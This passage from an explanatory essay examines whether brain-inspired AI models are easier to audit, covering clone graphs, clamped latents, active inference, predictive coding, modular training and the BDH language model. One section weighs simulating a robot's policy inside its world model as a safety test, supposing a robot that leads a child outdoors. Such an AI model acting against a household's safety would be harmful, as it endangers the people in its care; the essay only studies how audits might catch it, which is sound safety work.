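George and colleagues partly restore the overview by grouping the graph's states. They trained a model with 520 states on a maze of 16 rooms arranged in four blocks. A standard program for finding tightly connected groups in a network recovered the rooms, though it split some into two or three parts. A second pass recovered the four blocks. Planning by block, then room, then square took 25% fewer steps on average than planning on the full graph. The auditor could likewise look at a map of the house and then inspect one room at a time. Abstract knowledge might not divide so neatly, because a fact about money or permission could link to nearly everything.

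Even a small house can require a very large number of states, because a clone graph is in one state at a time and that state has to represent everything the robot needs to remember. With 100 places and 20 independent yes-or-no facts, such as whether the back door is locked and whether a child is at home, there could be about 105 million states. A factored model would keep one small graph for the places and one for each fact, 140 states in all, but it would also have to learn how the graphs affect one another, since whether a push opens the door depends on whether it is locked.

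*Bridging Cognitive Maps* (2023) uses one clone graph for positions in a W-shaped maze and another for the rule the animal is following, and both are small enough to plot. The rule graph needed 10 clones per observation for one rule and 32 for three. *Schema-based active inference* also uses clone graphs, to separate 105 locations that show only six colours. The model in *Learning dynamic cognitive map with autonomous navigation* has no fixed number of clones. As it explores, it links the places it has visited to those it predicts, and its tests against clone graphs used environments of 7 to 23 rooms. All of these are far smaller than the lowest estimate for one adult, which is 100,000 concepts.

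### Astera's program

In February 2026, George took on a much larger effort as Head of AI at the Astera Institute. The institute has committed over $1 billion to brain-inspired artificial general intelligence (AGI) over the coming decade, according to its co-founder Jed McCaleb (2026) in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, who worked on the 2021 and 2023 papers, will lead the development of world models with layers of latents for long-range planning. Astera's neuroscience division, led by Doris Tsao, is meant to supply ideas about how the brain does this and to receive new questions in return.

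McCaleb gives safety as one reason for the program. He writes that nobody can reliably interpret why current models make the decisions they do, and that principles from biology could lead to systems "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". This suggests that the new systems might be easier to understand, but he does not claim that people will be able to interpret them. Astera's *Neuro-AI*, a page on the research program, lists questions about continual learning, planning and latents, but none about interpretability.

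An older page, Astera's *Charting a path towards thinking machines*, has more on safety. It commits the team to assess risks as the research proceeds and to consider safety before releasing code or results. It also argues that finding one brain-like design to be much safer or more dangerous than another would be valuable in itself. McCaleb's 2026 announcement emphasizes openness, on the grounds that progress on AGI is better shared across the field than kept private. The explicit claims of readability come from the papers on clone graphs, and Astera has not said that its systems will use these graphs. A larger system might well keep the layers of latents but lose the fixed link between each state and one observation, which is what makes the graphs easy to label.

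### A planner that follows directions on a map

Hui Lin, Yukun Yang, Rong Zhao, Giovanni Pezzulo and Wolfgang Maass have built a planner on a different kind of cognitive map. They describe it in *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). Graz University of Technology (2026) describes the system as combining three mechanisms from the brain: a cognitive map, random sampling of possible next steps, and plans made of reusable parts.

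The map comes from earlier work by Stöckl, Yang and Maass (2024), *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan*. Their network learns to predict its next observation with a local learning rule. As it learns, it places the states of a problem in a high-dimensional space, where the direction from one state to another indicates which actions lead there. To plan, the newer system generates possible next steps at random, keeps one that points towards the goal, and repeats from the new position. It does not have to work out the whole route first, so it can adapt to a changed situation without retraining. The researchers tested it on two-dimensional movement, a higher-dimensional abstract space, and building a silhouette from blocks and taking it apart.

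The Columbus Post reports that the researchers found the planner's decisions comparatively easy to interpret. The university's announcement does not mention this, and neither account gives a measurement or names the systems compared. The claim is plausible for single decisions, because an auditor can list the steps the system considered and see how well each one pointed towards the goal. But the positions are harder to read than the states of a clone graph, because directions in a space of many dimensions have no names and nobody can plot the space without discarding most of it. If the robot avoided the back door, the auditor could see that the step pointed away from the goal, but not whether the lock was the reason.

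Maass told reporters that his group is also working on systems that justify an action by pointing to past experiences that support it. An auditor might find such explanations more useful than directions, since anyone can look at a recording of the robot failing to open the door. The auditor would still have to show that the experience influenced the choice, for instance by removing it from memory and checking whether the robot then tried the handle.

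## Running the model downward to see what a latent stands for

A latent near the top of a generative hierarchy has no fixed link to one observation, unlike a state in a clone graph. But every layer predicts the one below, so an auditor can set the latent to a chosen value, run the predictions down to the lowest layer, and look at the resulting image.

### Clamping one latent

Suppose the auditor of the household robot has found a latent that may stand for "back door locked". The auditor clamps the latent, or holds it fixed, at its high value. The model draws values for the other latents from its learned probabilities, uses them to draw values for the next layer down, and continues until it has an image. The light and viewing angle will vary between draws, so the auditor needs many images, perhaps 100. The auditor repeats the process with the latent clamped at its low value and the same random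 numbers, so that any difference between paired images comes from the latent. A series of images made by varying the latent over a range of values is called a latent traversal.

The result depends on what the auditor does with the layers above. Suppose it is evening half the time, and the owner locks the door 80% of the time in the evening and 10% of the time during the day. If the higher layers adjust to the clamped value, about 89% of the "locked" images will show dark windows, and the auditor might label the latent "night". If the higher layers keep the values they would have had anyway, half the images will show dark windows. The second set isolates what the latent itself changes, while the first also includes whatever usually accompanies a locked door.

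A recognition network, which goes from an image to a label, offers no such direct method. Many images lead to the same label, and the network has no rule for choosing one of them. The ImageNet network that Kerjan and colleagues trained with predictive coding has this limitation because its predictions run towards the label. To get a picture from such a network, researchers use a separate method called feature visualisation, which starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to increase the activity of one unit. The result tends to look like noise to people, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking images, and part of the picture then comes from those constraints rather than from the network.

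An auditor can clamp a feature in a transformer language model and read how the model's output changes, so a generative hierarchy has less of an advantage over a language model than over an image classifier. The hierarchy's remaining advantage is that it gives the auditor a picture at every level.

### Digits and distorted letters

Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh gave an early demonstration in *A fast learning algorithm for deep belief nets* (2006). Their network had three hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, with ten label units connected to the top layer. After training it on handwritten digits, they clamped one label unit, let the top two layers update each other for 1,000 rounds, and passed the result down to the pixels. Repeating this for each label produced images of the corresponding digit in varied handwriting. The researchers already knew what the label units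 stood for because they had supplied the labels. The demonstration did not identify what the 2,000 units in the top layer stood for.

Dileep George, who later developed clone graphs, led a team that built the recursive cortical network in 2017. It represents an object's outline separately from its surface, and builds outlines from smaller pieces that can shift a little relative to one another. The network solved 66.6% of one widely used type of CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Because it explains an image by generating it, a person can see which outline it assigned to each letter, including parts hidden behind a neighbouring letter. This helps with checking as well as labelling, since a wrong reading shows up as an outline in the wrong place. Letters are a favourable case, though, because they are easy to draw and people had already named them.

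### Renormalising generative models

Recent work in this tradition comes mostly from active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston in which perception, learning and action all serve to make an agent's model fit its experience. *From pixels to planning* (Friston, Heins and colleagues, 2024) introduces renormalising generative models, named after a method in physics for replacing a detailed description with a coarser one that keeps the important behaviour.

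In Friston and colleagues' digit model, the first level divides a 32 by 32 pixel image into 16 groups, the second combines these into four, and the third covers the whole image. Each distinct combination of states at one level becomes a single state at the next. A fourth level holds the ten digit classes. They built this structure from 13 examples of each digit, then trained it on 10,000 images, of which it used about 20%. The model classified 95.1% of test images correctly, and 99.8% of the half to which it assigned the highest probability, so an auditor can treat a low probability as a warning that the model does not explain an image well.

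They then ran the model downward. At each level, they generated a baseline image from the first state, switched one latent to another state, and subtracted the baseline from the new image. Friston and colleagues call the difference a projective field. Changes at the top two levels affected the whole image, while changes at the lower levels affected only a small area. Each lower-level latent has exactly one parent, so an auditor who switches one latent can attribute every change below it to that latent.

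The digit names at the top again came from people. Friston and colleagues supplied the correct class for each image during training, so the model did not learn on its own that there were ten digits. The third level better shows what an auditor would face. It started with 130 states, one for each example image, and someone could label each state by looking at the picture it generates.

Latents that stand for events generate short films or sounds instead of pictures. One model compressed a video of a dove flapping its wings into eight events per cycle. Another compressed a recording of jazz piano into 16 events, each a bar of music lasting 2.24 seconds, so an auditor could label each one by listening. In these models, one state generates the first of two states at the level below and the path to the second. Generating a film could help with the robot's lock, since "locked" has no reliable appearance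 in a still image. A film generated from a closed door and a push would show whether the door moved.

The numbers inside these models are also easier to interpret than ordinary weights. *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues, 2026) explains that learning adds to counts of how often a state occurred with an outcome, or how often one state followed another. An auditor could see from the counts whether the link between "bolt across" and "door stays shut" rests on two observations or two thousand. But the procedure that builds the hierarchy assigns each pattern to a single class before passing it up, which discards any uncertainty about the classification, so a higher level may treat an uncertain classification of the bolt as certain.

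### AXIOM and its built-in objects

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an active-inference system of that name that learns simple video games from pixels. The first of its four parts groups the pixels into objects, and the second assigns each object a type by its colour and shape. The third stores a shared set of simple motions, such as a ball in free flight or a paddle moving left. The fourth uses the object's state, the nearest other object, and the player's action to predict which motion comes next. It also predicts rewards.

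The model's designers decided that an object's latent would contain position, colour and size, and fixed which numbers encode each. An auditor therefore doesn't have to find or label these properties. For a game called Impact, the researchers drew a 32-step predicted sequence as coloured shapes moving on the screen. They also plotted where the model predicted rewards and punishments. A red cluster at the bottom marked where the player loses a point by missing the ball. The plot makes this predicted consequence readable without anyone having to interpret a neural network.

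The system learned quickly, playing each of ten games for 10,000 steps. It had between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3, a neural world model. *AXIOM* reports that the system's average score was on par with or higher than those of both competitors, DreamerV3 and BBF, in every game. But in the paper's results table, AXIOM averaged −49 in Drive, against −37 for BBF, and −68 in Cross, against −27 for DreamerV3. Scores varied a lot between runs in Cross but not much in Drive. AXIOM did far better than both competitors in several other games.

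How easily a latent can be read depends on the kind of world being modelled. The games use shapes of a single colour, and the researchers acknowledge that they engineered the assumptions about objects by hand. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) describes those assumptions as discrete objects, few interactions and nearly straight-line motion, which are typical of arcade games. Much of a household fits them poorly, including steam, curtains and a half-open drawer of cutlery. The survey *World Models* (2026) says that object-based models are more interpretable, but that they assume the environment divides cleanly into separate things and that the computation needed to model interactions grows with the square of the number of objects. A thousand objects make 499,500 pairs. AXIOM avoids most of this computation by considering only the nearest object, but whether the robot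 can open the back door may depend on a key in another room.

The labels may not last either. When the researchers changed the colours of objects halfway through a game, AXIOM created new types and had to relearn how the objects moved. If the owner painted the back door, a similar system might create a new entry for it, and the auditor's label would stay on the old one.

### Claims of explainability

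*Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (2023) makes the broadest claim, that committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem" at one level. It argues that such a system acts on explicit estimates of what is happening, so an explanation can refer to them. The paper also proposes systems that track their own decisions and report on them to users. It cites the success of active inference in explaining behaviour and brain responses through underlying beliefs.

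This success gives weaker support than it seems. According to *AXIOM*, researchers usually craft active-inference models by hand for a single task, using knowledge specific to it. They know what the states mean because they defined them, but the states of a learned model still need labels.

Zaghw and colleagues use "transparent" and "auditable" in a narrower sense. They translated the renormalising models' software from MATLAB to Python, derived its equations, and listed where the software departs from them. An outsider can now check how the algorithm works, which was hard before. The translation matched the original program on three demonstrations. They note that this shows the translation is faithful but does not independently validate the framework, and they leave comparisons with other methods to later work. Neither these tests nor those of AXIOM measured whether people could correctly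 interpret a learned state.

### When running it downward fails

Sometimes clamping a latent changes nothing. In a probabilistic hierarchy, a latent adds to the training loss whenever its value departs from the one the model predicts before processing the input. If the lower layers can predict the image well without the latent, training may leave it at that predicted value, where it carries no information. Casper Sønderby and colleagues reported in *Ladder Variational Autoencoders* (2016) that deep hierarchies trained in the ordinary way made little use of their upper layers. An auditor would notice because the "high" and "low" images would be identical. The stored knowledge would then be in the lower layers, where each latent controls only a small part of the scene and is much harder to match with an idea like "locked".

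A more common problem is a latent that changes several things at once. Researchers call a representation disentangled when each latent controls one independent factor, such as the bolt or the daylight. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that data alone cannot guarantee disentanglement. For any model with two or more independent, continuous latents, there are infinitely many others that produce the same distribution of images but in which every latent mixes all the factors. In the earlier example, "locked" and "dark outside" could be replaced by their sum and difference, and a traversal of the sum would show the bolt closing as the windows darkened.

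Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven collections of images. The random starting values and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-separated models without labels. Their proof leaves disentanglement possible, but only if designers build in assumptions about the data. Of the readable models above, AXIOM assumes separate objects with positions and colours, and the digit model assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together. These assumptions suit their data, but nobody has a comparable set for everything an adult knows.

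The pictures can also mislead people. Judy Borowski and colleagues tested feature visualisation in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021). They showed people pictures for one part of an image-recognition network, then asked which of two new photographs would activate that part strongly. People chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing synthetic pictures and 92% after seeing natural photographs that had activated it. Guessing would give 50%, so the synthetic pictures helped, but the much simpler method of showing natural photographs worked better.

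*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), by Roland Zimmermann and colleagues, describes a harder test, in which people predicted the effect of a change. They saw versions of a photograph with different parts covered and chose the one that would activate the unit more. They were right 60% of the time without any reference pictures, 68% with feature visualisations, and 66–67% with other kinds, including natural examples. These results concern recognition networks, and a generative hierarchy's samples may well look more natural. Still, the robot's auditor should also look at recorded scenes in which the latent was high, because a plausible set of generated pictures is not enough to show that a label is right.

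Samples can miss unusual cases too. Suppose the latent stands for "not worth trying", and one in 200 of the scenes it generates shows a jammed door. A set of 100 images would contain no jammed door about 61% of the time. The auditor would see only locked doors and choose the wrong label.

### Concepts without a picture

Some latents don't correspond to any particular image. If the auditor clamped "the child has permission to go out", the images might include a child putting on shoes, a parent nodding, or an empty hall. The same images could come from "the child is about to go out", which is also true of a child sneaking out without permission. Debt is even harder to identify from images, because a person who owes money looks the same as one who doesn't.

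Such concepts affect what happens over time, so a simulation may reveal more than a picture. With "permission" on, the model might predict that the child asks for the door to be opened and the robot opens it, whereas with it off, the robot might fetch a parent. A debt might appear as a series of payments, but only if the model can simulate several weeks and predicts something that shows the payments. Even then, rent and a debt would look alike until a payment was missed. A model that also predicts speech or text could generate sentences in which people mention the debt, which would help if the sentences came from the same latent and not just from a general tendency to generate talk about money.

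### Simulating a plan before acting on it

An auditor can examine a plan the same way, by fixing the current state and a sequence of actions and letting the model generate what follows. Active-inference planners already do this to choose actions. At each step, AXIOM simulates 64 to 512 possible futures and scores them by predicted reward and how much the agent would learn, which takes about a quarter to half a second.

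Some supporters of brain-like AI propose using these simulations as a safety test. Once people have mapped a world model, they could connect it to a policy, the part that chooses actions, and run the policy many times inside the model. They would reject the policy if it caused far more harm than people normally do. They could also include situations that might tempt it to misbehave. The robot's maker, for example, might simulate a thousand evenings in which a child stands at the back door and count how often the robot leads the child out. The proposal assumes that the policy plans only with this world model and that people can separate the two.

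The first objection is that the outcomes are made of the same unlabelled latents as the plan. Byrnes raised this with his list of numbered nodes. A generative hierarchy partly solves the problem, because the auditor can turn the outcome into images and see a child standing in the garden. This works only for harm that the robot's camera would record. A plan that ruined the family's finances, or killed millions of people somewhere else, might end with an image of an ordinary kitchen. To count outcomes over thousands of simulations, a program would also have to recognise "child outdoors", using either another network or a latent that someone had already labelled.

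The world model may also be wrong. *Active Inference* (2026) notes that an active-inference agent needs some beliefs about the world to proceed, but that those beliefs need not be correct. Small errors add up over a long simulation. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, all the steps in a 32-step simulation will be right about 72% of the time, and all the steps in a 500-step simulation less than 1% of the time. These figures exaggerate the problem, because not every error changes the outcome. But a planner that searches for the highest predicted reward will tend to find plans whose reward the model overestimates.

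Planning in larger steps can shorten the simulation. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (Rangarajan, 2026) presents a planner that learns abstract states and actions, deriving the states from estimates of which places an agent is likely to visit next and later. A trip to the shop might then take ten steps instead of 500. The paper describes scaling active inference to large real-world problems as a remaining challenge, and an auditor would also have to check that each abstract step predicts the same outcome as the small steps it replaces.

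A simulation can also contain only what the model has learned. Friston and colleagues trained their Pong model on 1,024 frames chosen from 21,280 frames of random play, keeping only sequences that led from one hit to the next. The model learned 233 events, and its player never missed in the test they report. This is an efficient way to learn the game, but a simulation inside such a model would predict success for any plan it could represent, because it has no events in which the player fails. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that these models are brittle and do not recognise events they have not encountered.

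*Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that also keeps track of failure. Its planner works backwards from its goals to find the shortest route and excludes any move into a costly state. An auditor could read the excluded moves as a list of what the agent will avoid and check whether it includes leading a child outside. However, the planner adds an entry only after observing the cost. The robot's maker cannot wait for a child to be led outside, and to add the entry by hand, they would first have to know which state stood for the child being outside.

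Finding rare harms takes many simulations, even if the model is accurate. If a policy led a child out once in every 1,000 simulated evenings, there would be about a 74% chance of not seeing it in 300 evenings, and it would take about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Running that many takes little compute for a small model but may take a lot for a large one. A simulated accident gives the maker a good reason to investigate or reject a policy, but a run of safe evenings is weaker evidence because the danger may come from something the model does not represent.

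The maker can at least measure the simulator's accuracy by starting it from the first minutes of evenings the robot has already recorded and comparing its predictions with what happened. This would give an error rate for ordinary evenings, but the recordings would contain few evenings, if any, on which a child tried to leave.

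## Whether local learning and modular structure make a model easier to take apart

Simulating a plan means running the whole world model, so an audit would be easier if the model could be divided into pieces that someone could study one at a time. Supporters of brain-like AI often expect this because the brain changes each connection using only signals at its two ends, and because its connections form clusters. But local learning doesn't guarantee clusters, which can also form in networks trained by backpropagation.

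### What a local rule gives an auditor

The best-known local learning rule comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when the cell at one end helps to make the cell at the other end fire. The simplest version is

change in weight = η × activity at the sending end × activity at the receiving end

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose the household robot has a unit for "bolt across" with an activity of 0.8 and a unit for "handle stuck" with an activity of 0.5. With η at 0.1, the connection between them grows by 0.04. Predictive coding uses a prediction error in place of one of the activities, so a connection stops changing once its predictions are right. Backpropagation also multiplies an activity by an error, but it has to carry that error back through every later layer.

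With a local learning rule, an auditor can explain any change in a connection by looking at the two units it joins. If the robot kept a log, the auditor could see that the bolt connection grew on Tuesday evening because both units were active then. This explanation helps only if the units have labels, because otherwise the log would show only that unit 1984357 was active at the same time as unit 9238572.

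### When predictive coding matches backpropagation

In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed that a predictive-coding network can approximate backpropagation using only local rules. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), the latents settle first, and for certain parameter settings the weight changes that follow converge to those of backpropagation. *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (2022) describes one such setting, in which the output precision is very low. The correct answer then pulls only weakly on the network, so the latents stay close to their values before the answer was supplied.

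A chain of three units shows the effect. The input is 1, the first connection has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 2, so the network outputs 2. The correct output is 4. Predictions run from the input towards the output, as in most classifiers. The table gives the weight change under each method, before multiplying by η.

| Variance at the output | Connection | Backpropagation | Predictive coding |
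|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | Second | 2 | 0.72 |
| 100 | First | 0.04 | 0.0385 |
| 100 | Second | 0.02 | 0.0200 |

With a variance of 1, the middle unit moves from 1 to 1.8 as it settles, and the two methods assign different shares of the error to each connection. With a variance of 100, it moves only to 1.04, and the shares are almost the same. The weight changes are then tiny, but a larger learning rate η compensates.

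*Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (2020) extends this result from simple layered networks to almost any standard design, and reports performance comparable to backpropagation on tasks much harder than handwritten digits. *Predictive Coding Can Do Exact Backpropagation on Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) shows that predictive coding can match backpropagation exactly in networks that process images and sequences. *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models* (2022) places predictive coding in a family of methods that all approach backpropagation as the change in activity during settling shrinks toward zero.

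*On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* (2021) examines the "fixed prediction assumption", under which every prediction keeps its original value while the errors settle. This assumption makes predictive coding algorithmically equivalent to backpropagation, and the paper questions whether it still counts as more biologically plausible than backpropagation.

When predictive coding matches backpropagation exactly, both methods turn the same starting weights into the same network, so the local rule doesn't make the network easier to read. When the match is only approximate, the two networks may differ, but nothing in these results suggests that predictive coding would produce more units a person could name. If a cortex-like model is easier to read, the reason must be its architecture, a sparsity penalty, or settling that moves the latents a long way.

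### Where the two rules differ

Networks whose latents do move a long way learn differently from networks trained with backpropagation. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the activity changes as a result. In predictive coding, the activity first settles into a pattern that fits the new observation, and the weights then change to make that pattern easier to reproduce. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024), Yuhang Song and colleagues argue that this reduces interference, in which learning one thing damages another.

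In the robot, one latent might respond to the back door and predict both a bolt and a handle, with every weight at 1. The owner removes the bolt. After one backpropagation step with η at 0.1, the bolt prediction falls from 1 to 0.81, but the handle prediction also falls, to 0.90, because both depend on the same latent. Predictive coding lowers the bolt prediction to 0.92 and the handle prediction only to 0.99. For the same drop in the bolt prediction, backpropagation lowers the handle prediction more than three times as much.

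This would make a day's learning easier to review, since a lesson about the bolt would disturb fewer unrelated beliefs, but it would not make the latent easier to label. Comparisons of what the two rules learn have measured things other than ease of labeling. Kerjan and colleagues compared accuracy, and Gütlin and colleagues compared resemblance to the human visual cortex. A network could do well on both measures without having any more units that we could name.

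### Measuring modules

A module is a group of units with more or stronger connections inside the group than to the rest of the network. The physicist Mark Newman's measure of modularity, Q, compares the share of connections that fall within groups with the share expected if the same units were wired at random:

Q = Σ_c [ L_c / m − (d_c / 2m)² ]

Here m is the number of connections in the network, L_c is the number inside group c, and d_c is the sum of the connections of each unit in the group, which counts internal ones twice. If a network has ten connections, with four inside each of two groups and two running between them, 80% are internal. Random wiring would give 50%, so Q is the difference, 0.3. If all the units belonged to one group, Q would be 0.

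A program finds the groups by searching for the division of the network with the highest modularity score, Q. The search will find some apparent structure even in random networks, so researchers need to compare a trained network with random ones that have the same number of connections.

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes how modular structure can make a system easier to predict. It calls a system nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly and the parts interact weakly with one another. Simon's example is a well-insulated building whose rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out within each room in a few hours, while differences between rooms last for days. Someone could therefore predict a cubicle's temperature over the next hour from its own room alone. To predict it over the next week, they would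 also need the other rooms' average temperatures, but not the temperature of each cubicle in them.

An auditor could treat a nearly decomposable world model in the same way, studying the part that deals with doors on its own and summarising everything else. But Q counts connections without regard to what they carry. Suppose the robot's door module has 1,000 internal connections and one link to the planner, which carries the information that the door is locked. Removing that link would hardly change Q, but the link would determine whether the robot led a child to the door.

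### Training networks to form modules

Ordinary training rarely produces clean modules. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (2025), Satvik Golechha and colleagues found that the clusters in already trained models were heavily entangled, so they added a training term that rewards keeping connections within clusters. The resulting networks had smaller circuits that overlapped less, as measured by automated methods. They tested image classifiers, a small transformer that did modular addition, and language models.

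In *Seeing is Believing* (2023), Liu, Gan and Tegmark modeled their training method on the brain, where long connections use more resources. The method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every unit a position in space and penalizes each connection in proportion to its length. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) lists its three ingredients: a penalty on the total size of the weights, a penalty that grows with distance, and swaps of units' positions. The swaps are necessary because units that work together may start far apart, and moving them closer shortens their connections without changing the computation.

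Liu and colleagues applied this to small problems, including formulas, classification and arithmetic on whole numbers. When a formula consisted of independent parts, the trained network split into pieces that were visible in a drawing. In the later evaluation, programs that search for the circuit behind a behaviour worked faster on such networks and found better circuits. But the researchers had written the formulas, so they knew what the pieces ought to be. An auditor who saw the same drawing for the robot would have no formula to compare the two clusters with.

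In *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings* (2023), Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues trained networks to remember a goal and then choose a move towards it. They placed each network's 100 units in a three-dimensional box and penalized long or poorly placed connections. The networks became modular, and units with similar functions ended up near each other. The units also had mixed selectivity, meaning that a single unit responded to a combination of task variables. An auditor could have used the clustering to decide which region to search, but many of the units there would have had no simple description.

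Topographic models apply a related constraint to what the units do, by training neighbouring units on an imaginary sheet to behave alike, as neighbouring cells in the visual cortex do. Mayukh Deb and colleagues built several in *TopoNets* (2025), including image networks and language models of up to 125 million parameters, and report little loss in performance. An auditor could use the sheet as a map, with the label for one unit as a good first guess for its neighbours, but would still have to work out the first labels.

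The loss of performance was also small in other recent experiments. *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026) trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Networks trained in the usual ways had disordered weights, with no separate pathway for any class. A dense network trained with competition between its units formed functional modules, in which strong negative connections suppressed the pathways of rival classes. A third design, which kept its experts completely separate, was practically as accurate as the competitive network. In *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026), an agent that had to navigate while avoiding a predator even scored higher on average with specialised modules than with one central recurrent network, in studies of three and six random seeds.

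These problems are easy for networks of this size, so the networks have spare units to organise neatly. This kind of structure could reduce performance more when a model needs every connection to store what it has learned. Weight-sparse transformers, which are trained to keep most connections at zero, already show a clearer loss. Nobody has measured this loss in a model with millions of concepts.

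### The Dragon Hatchling

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes BDH, a language model design from the company Pathway that combines local rules, sparse activity and modules. It uses a very large number of simple units, with 32,768 in a model of 25 million parameters. Their activities are never negative, and about 5% of them are active at a time, even though training doesn't penalize activity. Activity also falls when the input is predictable. In a test with an eight-letter word repeated eight times, between 4% and 7.5% of the units in one layer were active when the word first appeared, and about 2.5% during the repetitions. An auditor could use a rise in activity as a sign that the input was unexpected, as with the errors in a predictive hierarchy.

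A transformer's attention looks back over a growing list of earlier positions in the text. Pathway's *From attention to synapses* (2026) explains how BDH replaces this list with a fixed-size table. Each entry belongs to a pair of units, and Kosowski and colleagues call it a synapse. When one unit's activity precedes another's, the synapse between them grows by the product of the two activities, which is Hebb's rule.

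The local rule governs only this short-term memory. Backpropagation sets the permanent weights, as it does in a transformer. In a discussion on the Hugging Face page for *The Dragon Hatchling*, a reply from the project's side says that the work is mostly about such "fast weights" and less about how to train the slow ones. When Kosowski and colleagues removed the part of backpropagation that carries errors back through time, prediction losses on English text rose to between 0.75 and 1.05 (lower is better). A model that ignores the sentence it is supposed to translate reaches about 0.65, so the translator had lost its ability to match ideas across languages.

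#### The currency synapse

Kosowski and colleagues claim that individual synapses have single meanings. They searched a translation model, trained on proceedings of the European Parliament, for synapses whose values separated sentences about a concept from other sentences. They found one whose value rises when the model reads the name of a currency, and another whose value rises at the name of a country. The currency synapse responds to both "British Pound" and "livre sterling". They tested it on 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that did not mention currencies, all written by ChatGPT. In about 95% of the possible pairs of one currency sentence and one politics sentence, the currency sentence gave the synapse the higher value.

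Pathway's *What emerges in trained BDH models* (2026) treats this test's p-value, below 10⁻¹⁴, as proof of interpretability. The p-value shows that the difference between the two sets is very unlikely to be due to chance, but not that the synapse responds only to currency. The synapse might also respond to sentences about bank loans, prices or budgets, and a contrast set drawn from politics could easily contain too few of them to tell. An auditor would have to test such sentences before relying on the label "currency".

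The evidence is also correlational. Setting the synapse to zero and checking whether the translation of "pound" changed would show whether the model uses it. The test would be indirect, because the version that runs on ordinary hardware stores the synapse table in compressed form, with 256 numbers per unit. The researchers reconstructed the synapses from the model's past activity, removed negative values and discarded small ones. Two synapses are also very few compared with the 67 million possible pairs in one block of 8,192 units, and finding them this way requires someone to think of the concept first.

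#### The modules and the merged model

To support their claim of modularity, Kosowski and colleagues trained a 24-million-parameter model from five random seeds. They multiplied its weight matrices together to get the strength of the connection between every pair of units. In each model, 12 of the 16 blocks of the resulting matrix had the expected tail of unusually strong connections. They then analysed one block from one model that they chose as representative. Keeping only the 46,820 strongest of its 67 million entries left a highly modular network. Modularity peaked at a slightly lower threshold and stayed almost constant with more than a million entries kept, while in random networks of the same density it fell towards zero.

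This is decent evidence of groups, though it comes from a network that, in its sparsest form, leaves out more than 99.9% of the entries. A drawing of the network suggests a dense core with a loosely connected periphery. That would be less convenient to audit than separate clusters, because almost any path could run through the core. Kosowski and colleagues do not assign a meaning to any of the groups.

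Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether such a model can be taken apart. They trained a model to translate between English and Spanish and made two copies. They then taught one copy French and the other Portuguese, and joined the two side by side. Anyone who inspects the joined model knows exactly which units came from which copy.

| Task | Loss in the specialised copy | Loss in the joined model |
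|---|---|---|
| French to English | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Portuguese to English | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| English to French | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| English to Portuguese | 0.33 | 0.86 |

The joined model translated into English almost as well as the copies did, but when asked for French or Portuguese it produced a mixture of languages. Although the two halves had clear boundaries and known histories, the joined model's output still depended on how they interacted. A little more training on all the languages fixed the translations, but it would also have changed the weights in both halves, so labels made before that training would need to be checked again.

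#### Scale and outside checks

Kosowski and colleagues compared BDH's performance with that of GPT-2-style transformers at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. On translation, an extended variant of BDH matched the transformer at every size. But the evidence on modules comes from a much smaller model, and even a billion parameters is only a hundred-thousandth of the lowest estimate for the number of synapses in the human cortex, which is 100 trillion.

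Outsiders have confirmed that BDH trains, but their runs did not test its readability. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) describes a model of 25.3 million parameters that produces plausible Polish sentences. It calls the original probes compelling but notes that they are not a benchmark against sparse autoencoders or circuit analysis. SlayerLab's *BDH vs Linear-Attention Baselines* reports lower losses for BDH than for four competitors at 25 to 100 million parameters. All the losses, including BDH's, were above 2.4, which Kosowski and colleagues give as the level of a model that looks only at pairs of letters, so the comparison is weak evidence about well-trained models.

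Pathway's newer system is harder to examine. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) presents a 150-million-parameter model that solves 29.5% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of inferring visual rules from examples, at a very low cost. The model works through each puzzle in its hidden state without writing any steps in words, and its exact update rules are proprietary. Co-authors at Bielik AI and New York University carried out what the paper calls an independent audit. They reproduced the score without access to the weights, so they checked the model's behaviour but not its internals.

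### What a module boundary tells an auditor

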